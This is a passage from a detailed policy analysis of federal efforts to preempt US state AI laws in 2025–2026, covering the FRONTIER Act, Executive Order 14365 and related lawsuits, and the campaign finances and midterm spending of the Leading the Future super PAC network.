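The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and could last 90 days, renewable if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and people who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. None of the three state laws lets a state halt a model's development in this way.

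The bill would also bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The bill would therefore protect companies from improvised federal bans as well as from state rules.

A separate provision would displace some state injury law. After a catastrophe, people could sue the licensed auditor that had assessed the model only if the auditor's willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. They would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The bill does not give developers the same immunity. A court might decide that the preemption clause, which bars any "other requirement," also bars injury suits, but the exception for general laws should preserve ordinary negligence suits against developers.

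The narrower clause persuaded some critics to support the bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because its preemption reached too far, but it supported the revised bill by August, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"* from Lori Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said in a statement on Capitol Releases that the narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions should "inspire confidence".

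Carson acknowledged the improvements but still objected to the preemption. The June draft's preemption would have ended after three years, while the new bill's has no end date. The new preemption would also take effect immediately, although Carson expects the market for licensed auditors to take years to develop. Illinois's audit requirement could therefore be preempted well before the federal assessments were ready. ARI also criticized the sponsors for leaving out any way for whistleblowers to report violations, since the June draft had protected employees who reported them.

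The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September. By then, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed AI safeguards. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found more willingness to regulate AI but no quick way to pass a law. A few senators were still trying, but the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

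### How three state laws would have fared

The proposals differ most clearly in their effects on particular laws. The table shows these effects for New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's original AI Act and a typical state law against sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of a person made with AI). Colorado repealed its act shortly before the June draft appeared, but it is still a useful test because it placed duties on both developers and the businesses that used their systems.

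| State law | 2025 moratorium, House version | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Blocked for ten years, with no federal duties | Preempted for three years, with similar federal duties | Preempted indefinitely, with federal duties that are heavier in some ways |
| Colorado's original AI Act | Blocked for ten years, with no federal duties | Duties on users of AI survive; some duties on developers in doubt | Very likely survives |
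| A law against sexual deepfakes | Survives if it carries criminal penalties; otherwise in doubt | Survives if it targets people who make or share the images | Survives |

The moratorium would clearly have preempted the RAISE Act, which regulates AI models directly and imposes civil penalties, so none of the exceptions would have applied. The June draft would also have preempted it, because most of the act's duties concern what a company does before releasing a model. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override Illinois's similar law, but Trahan's office listed that law among those to be federalized, and FPF expected the clause to strongly affect all three frontier laws.

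Colorado's act applied to AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. The moratorium would have blocked it as a regulation of AI and automated decisions. Under the June draft, an employer using a hiring tool would still have had to assess its effects, because that duty arises after deployment. But if Colorado required a developer to document the tool's risks before selling it, the developer could have argued that this was a rule about development. The FRONTIER Act would probably not preempt Colorado's act, which was mainly about discrimination, not catastrophes or safety incidents.

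Whether these proposals would have preempted a state's deepfake law depends on how the state wrote it. The moratorium would not have preempted a law that made it a crime to share a fake sexual image of someone. A law that only let the victim sue would have been safer if it covered all fakes, not just those made with AI. The June draft would have preempted neither kind, because both regulate what people do with AI after its release. But it might have preempted a law requiring companies to build labels into the images their models produce. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt part of California's SB 942, which concerns such watermarks.

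### Rival bills and the current session

In September 2025, Michael Baumgartner, a Republican representative from Washington, introduced a five-year version of the moratorium as a separate bill. That month, Cruz proposed the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules but would not preempt state laws. Blackburn, who had led the vote against the 2025 moratorium, later proposed a national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would require AI developers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Members of Congress also introduced at least five bills on chatbots. None of these bills has become law.

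House plans from November 2026 would set minimum federal rules and keep stronger state laws in force. That would satisfy many critics of the June draft but would not give Leading the Future the uniform rules it has asked for.

Neither chamber appears to have voted on preemption since the midterms. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. The FRONTIER Act's supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers, where there may be more support for its safety duties and less for its preemption clause.

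Neither Leading the Future nor Build American AI appears to have publicly endorsed or opposed the June draft or the FRONTIER Act. This is surprising because the network had spent months asking for a national framework, and these were the most developed bipartisan proposals for one. Its donors' own plans suggest a possible explanation. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap, like the June draft, would leave the regulation of model development to Congress, but it proposes a short label where the sponsors wanted audits and safety plans. In its blueprint, OpenAI accepts audits but would not let the government block a release, as the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could. Endorsing either proposal might have divided the network's donors, and opposing either would have made it harder for the network to argue that it wanted federal rules at all.

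The network may also have lobbied privately, or judged that neither text would pass before the elections. Its public campaign for preemption is easiest to connect with the defense bill, for which the leaders had not published a text. After Obernolte and Trahan set out specific duties and limits, the network's supporters and critics could no longer tell from its public statements whether it would accept them.

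## White House action against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, shortly after House leaders stopped trying to add preemption to the defense bill, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" from Congress and directs federal officials to act against state AI laws until there is one. Trump argued that a patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, especially for startups, that some state laws force ideological bias into AI models, and that some regulate beyond the state's borders. The order singles out only one state law, Colorado's AI Act.

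The order did not preempt any state law by itself. A president cannot erase state law, but an agency can if Congress has given it that power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy advocacy group, is therefore too broad in its claim that no president or agency can do so. The legal dispute is mostly about whether the officials Trump instructed had enough power under the Constitution and existing statutes.

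| Instrument | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the Justice Department later backed a company in two lawsuits |
| Commerce Department's list of onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | No published list known |
| Conditions on broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Guidance delayed; no state known to have lost money over an AI law |
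| Conditions on other federal grants | None | No withheld grants known |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on AI disclosure | 90 days after the Commerce list | No preemptive standard known |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11, 2026 | No preempted state law known |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Published in March 2026 |

### Lawsuits against state laws

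Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws. The attorney general did so in *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo to all Justice Department employees. Trump's order suggests two main legal grounds, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows any other ground the attorney general finds.

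The commerce argument relies on the dormant commerce clause doctrine. Because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, courts sometimes strike down state laws that interfere with it, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Leading the Future's main backers, made this argument against state AI laws in September 2025. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the argument would probably fail against the best-known state AI laws. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) explains that in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court generally upheld state laws that do not purposely favor in-state businesses. California's and New York's frontier AI laws treat developers the same wherever they are based.

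Supporters of the argument prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz argued that laws such as the RAISE Act would do little for safety. Bullock answers that this is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislatures. The other ground, preemption by existing federal regulations, has a more basic weakness, since few federal regulations cover AI.

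In its first case, the Justice Department moved on April 24, 2026, to join the lawsuit xAI had filed two weeks earlier against Colorado's AI Act. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, rather than using either of the grounds above. In its view, the act required companies to prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

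No court has decided whether that is right. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case because the legislature might change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. On April 27, the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) gave xAI until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The lawsuit may have hastened the act's replacement in May, though legislators had long wanted to revise it.

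It is also unclear whether the department intervened in the Colorado case because of the executive order. Seven weeks after the intervention, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no indication that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law to enforce the order. That is true only in the narrow sense that the department joined a company's suit instead of filing its own and mentioned neither the order nor the task force in its announcement. But the announcement made the order's central complaint about Colorado, that the act forces AI models to "produce false results". Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, thought the intervention could mark a new effort to preempt state AI laws through litigation.

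The department's second known case was against a much more popular kind of law. Minnesota had banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic nude image, and set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

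Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban on September 4. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing, about three months after the law passed, and also found no irreparable harm. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment argument, and xAI has appealed. The ruling was also a defeat for the Justice Department, as Klasfeld (2026) wrote in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, but it does not settle whether the ban is constitutional.

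Minnesota's ban was an odd choice because the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Bullock had warned in December 2025 that the order exempted child safety laws only from the recommendation to Congress, and that the task force could still sue over them.

The Justice Department does not appear to have challenged the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. A draft of Trump's order that leaked in November 2025 criticized California's SB 53 by name and called catastrophic risk "purely speculative", but the final version left out both passages. Bullock took the omissions as a sign that a challenge to SB 53 had become less likely, though he still thought it probable.

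### The list of burdensome laws

The order also required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation identifying onerous state AI laws. At a minimum, it had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The second category could include the frontier laws, which mostly impose disclosure duties.

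A government department needs little legal authority to publish its opinion of a state law, and the opinion does not bind anyone. But other parts of the order depended on the list, which would have provided possible targets for lawsuits, determined which states could lose broadband money and started the countdown to the FCC's deadline.

Commerce does not appear to have published the list. In late April, six weeks after the list was due, Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the Justice Department had not said whether the Colorado case was part of the same work.

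### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock considered the threat to withhold federal money the part of the order most likely to affect state legislatures. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet service. States expected to have about $21 billion left after paying for construction. Trump directed the Commerce Department to deny the remaining money to states with onerous AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

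The 2025 moratorium also used broadband money as leverage, but Congress would have had to pass it. Here, the money was already allocated to the states under a formula written by Congress, which had not made the funding depend on AI policy. States could argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority and that the condition was coercive. The order claims that AI policy is connected to the funding because differing AI laws threaten broadband construction. Bullock found this hard to take seriously, because a law requiring AI companies to publish safety plans would hardly affect companies laying cable.

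States won a similar case in November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Department of Transportation had acted unlawfully that year in trying to make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. A challenge over broadband money would be harder, because the BEAD statute exempts the program from some of the usual rules for agency decisions and requires courts to defer heavily to the government. Bullock concluded that the outcome was uncertain.

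On March 6, 2026, NTIA, the Commerce agency that runs the program, delayed its guidance on which states might be ineligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer" at a House hearing in June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that state officials had mixed feelings about a new policy notice and that further guidance was not close. At the end of that month, states were still waiting to learn how they could use all their money, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

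No state is known to have lost broadband money because of an AI law. California disputed some of the federal conditions when it accepted BEAD funding in November, but the rules it wanted to keep enforcing were about net neutrality and telephone companies' duty to serve all customers (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

The order also told every federal agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. Such grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion the federal government gives state and local governments each year. A state that already had a targeted law could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while the grant lasted. The legal basis for the conditions would vary by grant, depending on how much discretion Congress had given the agency.

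Trump's threat over broadband money seems to have had little overall effect on state AI legislation. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that states had introduced more AI bills by June 2026 than in the year before, including bills by Republicans. Illinois passed its audit law almost unanimously, and the law's sponsor, Democratic state Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent". The threat could still have deterred some states without being carried out. A poor state with many rural residents has more reason to avoid a dispute over broadband money than California or New York does, and a legislature that quietly shelved an AI bill would leave little evidence of why.

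### The requests to the FCC and FTC

Trump's order asked Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were the likely targets. The order does not name a statute that would allow the FCC to set such a standard. Carr had earlier said the FCC was looking at whether the Communications Act gave it authority over AI.

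The main objection is that the act lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. The FCC lost *Louisiana Public Service Commission* because there, too, Congress had not given it the power to act. Even Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock describes as a staunch supporter of preemption, called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The FCC's deadline depended on Commerce's list, so the FCC did not have to begin unless Commerce published one.

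Trump asked the FTC to issue a policy statement arguing that its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws requiring AI models to alter truthful outputs. Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination was probably the target again. Bullock found no earlier case of the FTC using its ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Colorado's act prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful, and none of its requirements appeared to make a model give false answers. Policy statements generally cannot preempt state law, though a company could cite one in court. Colorado has since replaced the act.

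### The White House's framework for Congress

Finally, the order called for a recommendation that Congress pass a uniform federal policy preempting state laws. Congress has the power to do so. The order barred Trump's advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or state governments' own use of AI, and it left room for other exceptions.

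In March 2026, the White House published its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose undue burdens and to bar states from regulating how companies develop AI. Under the proposal, states also could not penalize a developer for other people's unlawful use of its model, or unduly burden the use of AI for things that would be lawful without it. They could still enforce general laws, including those that prohibit fraud or protect children and consumers, and could decide where data centers go.

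The framework divides power between Congress and the states much as Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap does, and it would very likely preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Minnesota's nudification ban would also be at risk, because it punishes companies for images that users create with their tools.

In the framework, the White House also asked for federal legislation on children, intellectual property and free speech, so the framework offered more than the 2025 moratorium. But the White House did not ask for the safety plans and incident reports that the state frontier laws require. Bullock, like NOTUS, had already called "federal framework" a euphemism, and thought the order's main goal was to remove state laws. The bipartisan House bills that followed in June and July combined preemption with much heavier duties than the White House had requested.

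### The change of tone in fall 2026

On September 14, 2026, Trump was still calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

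If the companies meet that date, they will have auditors a year before Illinois law requires audits. But the voluntary accord does not preempt the Illinois law, and a company that breaks a promise made under the accord does not face the penalties that Illinois can seek. The administration also still did not support legislation. *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (Charles, 2026) reported on the day of the signing that Blanche opposed new AI laws because he considered existing ones sufficient.

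In November the Justice Department created a second AI task force, with a different purpose from the one set up in January to challenge state laws. The new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and serves as its main link to the White House's AI task force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Its stated concern is manipulation of the technology by "bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*).

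In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. These statements are consistent if the guardrails are voluntary or light. They make it less likely that Trump would accept a law with duties as heavy as those in the FRONTIER Act, though he could still sign one.

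### Relations between the network and the White House

Leading the Future and the White House both want one national set of AI rules instead of differing state rules, and both cite competition with China as the justification. When the network launched in August 2025, reporters expected its agenda to align closely with the agenda of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks later played a large part in the executive order, which requires officials to consult the adviser on the lawsuits, the list of state laws, the grant conditions and the requests to both commissions.

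NBC News reported in October 2025 that White House aides resented the network's plans to support candidates from both parties. Supporting both parties makes sense for donors who want a federal law that outlasts one administration, because such a law will probably need Democratic votes. But it also meant that AI investors who shared the president's aims would be paying to elect his opponents while he was trying to keep Republican majorities.

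They later also disagreed about state law, at least about which laws to accept until Congress acts. The network supports New York's amended RAISE Act, which the White House framework would very likely preempt.

Separately from their donations to Leading the Future, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in the second half of 2025. The gift could have earned them goodwill or access even while White House aides were annoyed with the network, but its size does not show what they wanted in return, if anything.

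The timing gives some reason to suspect that the network influenced the order. The draft leaked within days of Nathan Leamer's visit to the White House on November 18, 2025, and shortly before the network's $10 million campaign began. But since the draft leaked so soon after the visit, work on it had probably started beforehand.

The administration had also adopted the aim of preemption before the network launched. Its AI Action Plan raised the possibility of FCC preemption in July 2025, a month before the launch, and the White House had backed earlier attempts at preemption in Congress. Donor influence is more plausible for the order's interstate commerce argument, because Andreessen Horowitz had published that argument three months before the order, and Bullock presumes that the order refers to the firm's version. But this would be the influence of one donor's legal argument. Several other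 commentators had also made it, and the Justice Department did not use it in Colorado.

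## Campaign finance records: where the money came from and where it went

Leading the Future announced in January 2026 that its whole network, including its nonprofit side, had taken in $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in hand. The $125 million is about two and a half times what its super PACs had reported raising. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which the lead super PAC filed with the FEC on the day of the announcement, lists receipts of $50.3 million and cash of $39.3 million.

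### How the $125 million compares with the filings

Four people account for almost all of the $50.3 million. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million, which is attributed equally in the filing to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

The affiliated super PACs had little money of their own. Think Big took in $5.5 million and American Mission $5.25 million, but $5 million of each was a transfer from Leading the Future, according to NOTUS. The rest was $500,000 from the investor Ron Conway and $250,000 from Joe Lonsdale's company. With the transfers counted only once, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised $50.8 million and held $49.6 million at the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million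 Midterm Haul* (2026).

About $74 million of the announced total therefore does not appear in the filings. Some of it must have gone to the nonprofit, Build American AI, whose income the FEC filings do not cover. The announced $70 million in hand was about $20 million more than the super PACs held, and the nonprofit side is the only known part of the network that could have held the difference.

Much of the rest was probably pledges. According to the super PAC, the Brockmans had promised $50 million in total (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*), and they had paid half by the end of 2025. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. If the network had already counted that $25 million and the Brockmans' unpaid half in January, pledges made up $50 million of the $125 million, and the remaining $24 million or so was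 the nonprofit's income. Build American AI would then have spent a little under $4 million by the new year, which is plausible for a group five weeks into a $10 million campaign.

This is only a reconstruction, since the network has not published a breakdown, but the network's next announcement supports it. In April the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That was roughly $15 million more than in January, but the super PAC alone had received $25 million since then. Unless the figures were very loosely rounded, the January total must already have included some of that money.

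NOTUS also reported that Leading the Future gave $5 million to Build American AI in 2025, but that does not fit the super PAC's filing. The filing shows total spending of $11 million, of which $10 million went to other political committees, which leaves about $1 million for everything else. Build American AI may have received the $5 million directly from donors, or at another time.

The announced total has also caused confusion. Koltai (2026) writes in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that FEC filings show $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. The filings show $75 million from them, even including the 2026 gifts.

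### The money dries up, at least in public

The table lists the gifts from outside the network that its super PACs have disclosed.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| August 22, 2025 | Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| September 12, 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
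| October 21, 2025 | Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 |
| By December 31, 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 |
| February 11, 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |

These gifts total $75.85 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave 66 percent and the Brockmans 33 percent. Citation Needed gives a higher total, $80.8 million, because it includes the $5 million that Leading the Future transferred to Think Big in 2025.

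The February gifts left the lead super PAC with more than $51 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). They are the last large gifts in its filings. Axios reported that the super PAC gave $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter and ended June with $31.5 million, about what it would have had with no new donations. Hashim and Irwin noted in October that it reported no new donations in the third quarter, and they described the group as "in dire straits".

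That description may be too strong, because the nonprofit seems to have grown while the super PAC's income stopped. If Build American AI held about $20 million at the start of 2026, its balance had more than doubled by the end of August, when Curi reported that it had about $50 million. Leading the Future could have supplied at most about $12 million of the increase, because $40 million of the roughly $52 million it had paid out by early November went to Think Big and American Mission, according to Koltai. So donors may have moved to the nonprofit, which does not have to name them. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the rival Public First network, made a similar charge in October, saying that Leading the Future was "going dark".

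Rivera-Rodriguez also said that the group's biggest backers were "walking away", which is true of Greg Brockman. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI staff there were no plans for a second $25 million, and quotes the phrase "so much of a distraction". Brockman did not take back the first $25 million, but if the announced totals included the full $50 million pledge, they overstated what the network would receive.

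Pressure from OpenAI's employees seems to have been the main cause of Brockman's decision. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, credits them with it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. On June 1, Gizmodo reported, OpenAI published a statement that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that the company did not direct the group's activities "or have visibility into their operations". By July, seven OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose the network their president was funding, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against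 Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

The filings list the Brockmans, not OpenAI, as donors, which supports one point in the company's statement. They cannot show whether OpenAI had any say in how the group spent the money. Transformer reports that one of the super PAC's operatives described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say", and Hashim and Irwin say that Lehane helped found the group.

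Conway's change of heart mattered less financially, because Conway's disclosed gift was less than 1 percent of the total. In October, Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said the investor regretted ever giving to the operation, according to Hashim and Irwin. Conway is a major Democratic donor, so the regret was awkward for a network that presents itself as bipartisan. No similar report has appeared about Andreessen or Horowitz, who gave twice as much as the Brockmans.

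### Primaries first, then safe seats

By October 26, 2026, the network had spent $27.38 million on primaries and $7.4 million on general election races, so primaries accounted for almost four-fifths of its campaign spending. Many House districts are so heavily Republican or Democratic that the primary decides who will represent them. Fewer people also vote in primaries, so the same amount of money can have more effect.

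The total later reached $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed. Half supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed Alex Bores, a Democrat and the only candidate the network reported spending against.

In the general election, the network mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) calculated that only 5 percent of direct spending by the two main AI networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had gone to contested general election races. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of that analysis, reports that 31 percent of Leading the Future's own general election spending had gone to races rated competitive by one independent rating, all of it for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. That share comes to about $2.3 million.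 Graham's total eventually reached $5.2 million, so the South Carolina race probably accounts for most of what the network spent in the last week of the campaign.

The network could have spent more, since it reported $34 million in cash across its committees in its last filings before the election. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told The Intercept that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On this account, the network held back because its support had become a liability in close races.

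Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept, so this explanation comes only from outsiders. Another explanation also fits the records. In July the group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its money would go towards "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". A member with a safe seat may stay in Congress for decades, so a donor who wants lasting allies has reason to choose safe seats over marginal ones, even when the public likes the donor's cause. But only Claypool's explanation accounts for why the spending slowed so much after the primaries.

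### The campaign against Alex Bores

The network's largest campaign was in New York's 12th District, a heavily Democratic district in Manhattan where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. By October 26, Think Big had spent $8.16 million against Bores, the assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act. This was about 23 percent of what the network had spent on federal races by then, and more than it spent to support any candidate.

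Public First spent even more to help Bores, through Jobs and Democracy, its super PAC for Democratic races. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous tracker, followed the contest filing by filing. The tracker promotes a pledge against AI money in politics, but its figures for the race agree closely with those from other analyses. The table gives its running totals for the last weeks before the vote on June 23.

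| Date of log entry | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| May 31–June 1 | $4.06 million | $3.03 million |
| June 5 | $6.3 million | $3.49 million |
| June 13 | $6.80 million | $5.70 million |
| June 17 | $7.81 million | $6.85 million |
| June 19 | $8.15 million | $8.33 million |
| June 22 | $8.1 million | $10.8 million |

Think Big faced little opposing spending at first. By the end of March it had reported spending $2.4 million against Bores, while Jobs and Democracy had reported less than $750,000 in support of him even by April 10. In early June, Think Big disclosed another $2.13 million in a single filing, mostly for television. Public First made up the difference only in the last two weeks, when many voters may already have formed a view of Bores and early voting had probably begun.

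Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Sledge puts the two networks' final spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which implies that about $13 million supported him. His supporters in the AI industry and its safety movement therefore outspent the opposing network by more than half. That makes it hard to attribute his loss to the amount Think Big spent, though its early start may have helped, and negative advertising may work differently from positive advertising.

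The money spent against Bores is easier to trace than the money spent for him. Think Big got nearly all its funds from Leading the Future, whose donors are public. Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million in the second quarter from Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors, and $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave that super PAC $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that the group not use the money for elections. The group can still pay for its other work with Anthropic's money and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

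The campaign could have deterred other legislators whether or not it decided the race. An $8 million campaign is a large risk for any state legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill and later running for Congress. But Bores also had $13 million in support, so the same legislator might conclude that a fight over AI attracts defenders too. Bores similarly told The Intercept that the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue.

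The network also did not get a clear ally in the seat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, after winning the primary, endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin called this "hardly a win for Leading the Future". Whether this was a win depends on what the group wanted. Aggressive federal regulation could still preempt state law, but it would not be the light regulation that most of the group's donors have asked for.

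### What the advertisements talked about

The filings on the Bores race list the cost and medium of each purchase, such as cable television, mail or text messages, but not its content. They therefore do not show how much of the $8.16 million was spent on messages about the RAISE Act, or about AI at all.

Koltai's study for Bellingcat, an investigative journalism group, is the best evidence of what the two networks generally told voters. It covered more than 300 online video campaigns for or against midterm candidates and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Leading the Future's donors ultimately paid for advertisements both for and against MAGA, Trump's political movement. In Utah, Think Big told voters they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior".

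Public First's super PACs did the same thing in Texas, where some of their advertisements supported Trump and others criticized him. One group backed Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican, and another backed Colin Allred, a Democrat. None of the four advertisements mentioned AI.

This is a sensible way to win a primary, since a dispute over state and federal authority is unlikely to move voters. Fairshake had also run many advertisements that had nothing to do with crypto. But when voters choose a candidate advertised as a fighter for or against Trump, the result doesn't show what they think about AI regulation. The candidate can easily find out who paid for the advertisements and why, because the groups publish their aims.

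### Who got the support

The next table lists the seven candidates who received the most support, by Citation Needed's totals, and five others whose races or records help explain the network's choices. Several of them have only one recorded vote on preemption, the May 2025 House vote on the budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium.

| Candidate and race | Spending in support | House committee seat | Record on preemption |
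|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $5.2 million | None (senator) | None known |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), Illinois 2nd District | $1.4 million | None (former member) | None known |
| Julia Letlow (R), Louisiana Senate | $1.2 million | Appropriations | Voted for the budget bill |
| Ben McAdams (D), Utah 1st District | $1.1 million | None (former member) | None known |
| Ritchie Torres (D), New York 15th District | $1.1 million | Financial Services | Voted against the budget bill |
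| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois 8th District | $1.1 million | None (former member) | None known |
| Joseph Morelle (D), New York 25th District | $985,500 | House Administration | Voted against the budget bill |
| Chris Gober (R), Texas 10th District | $747,550 | None | None known |
| Andy Barr (R), Kentucky Senate | $676,000 | Financial Services | Voted for the budget bill |
| Jimmy Panetta (D), California 19th District | $599,000 | Ways and Means | Voted against the budget bill |
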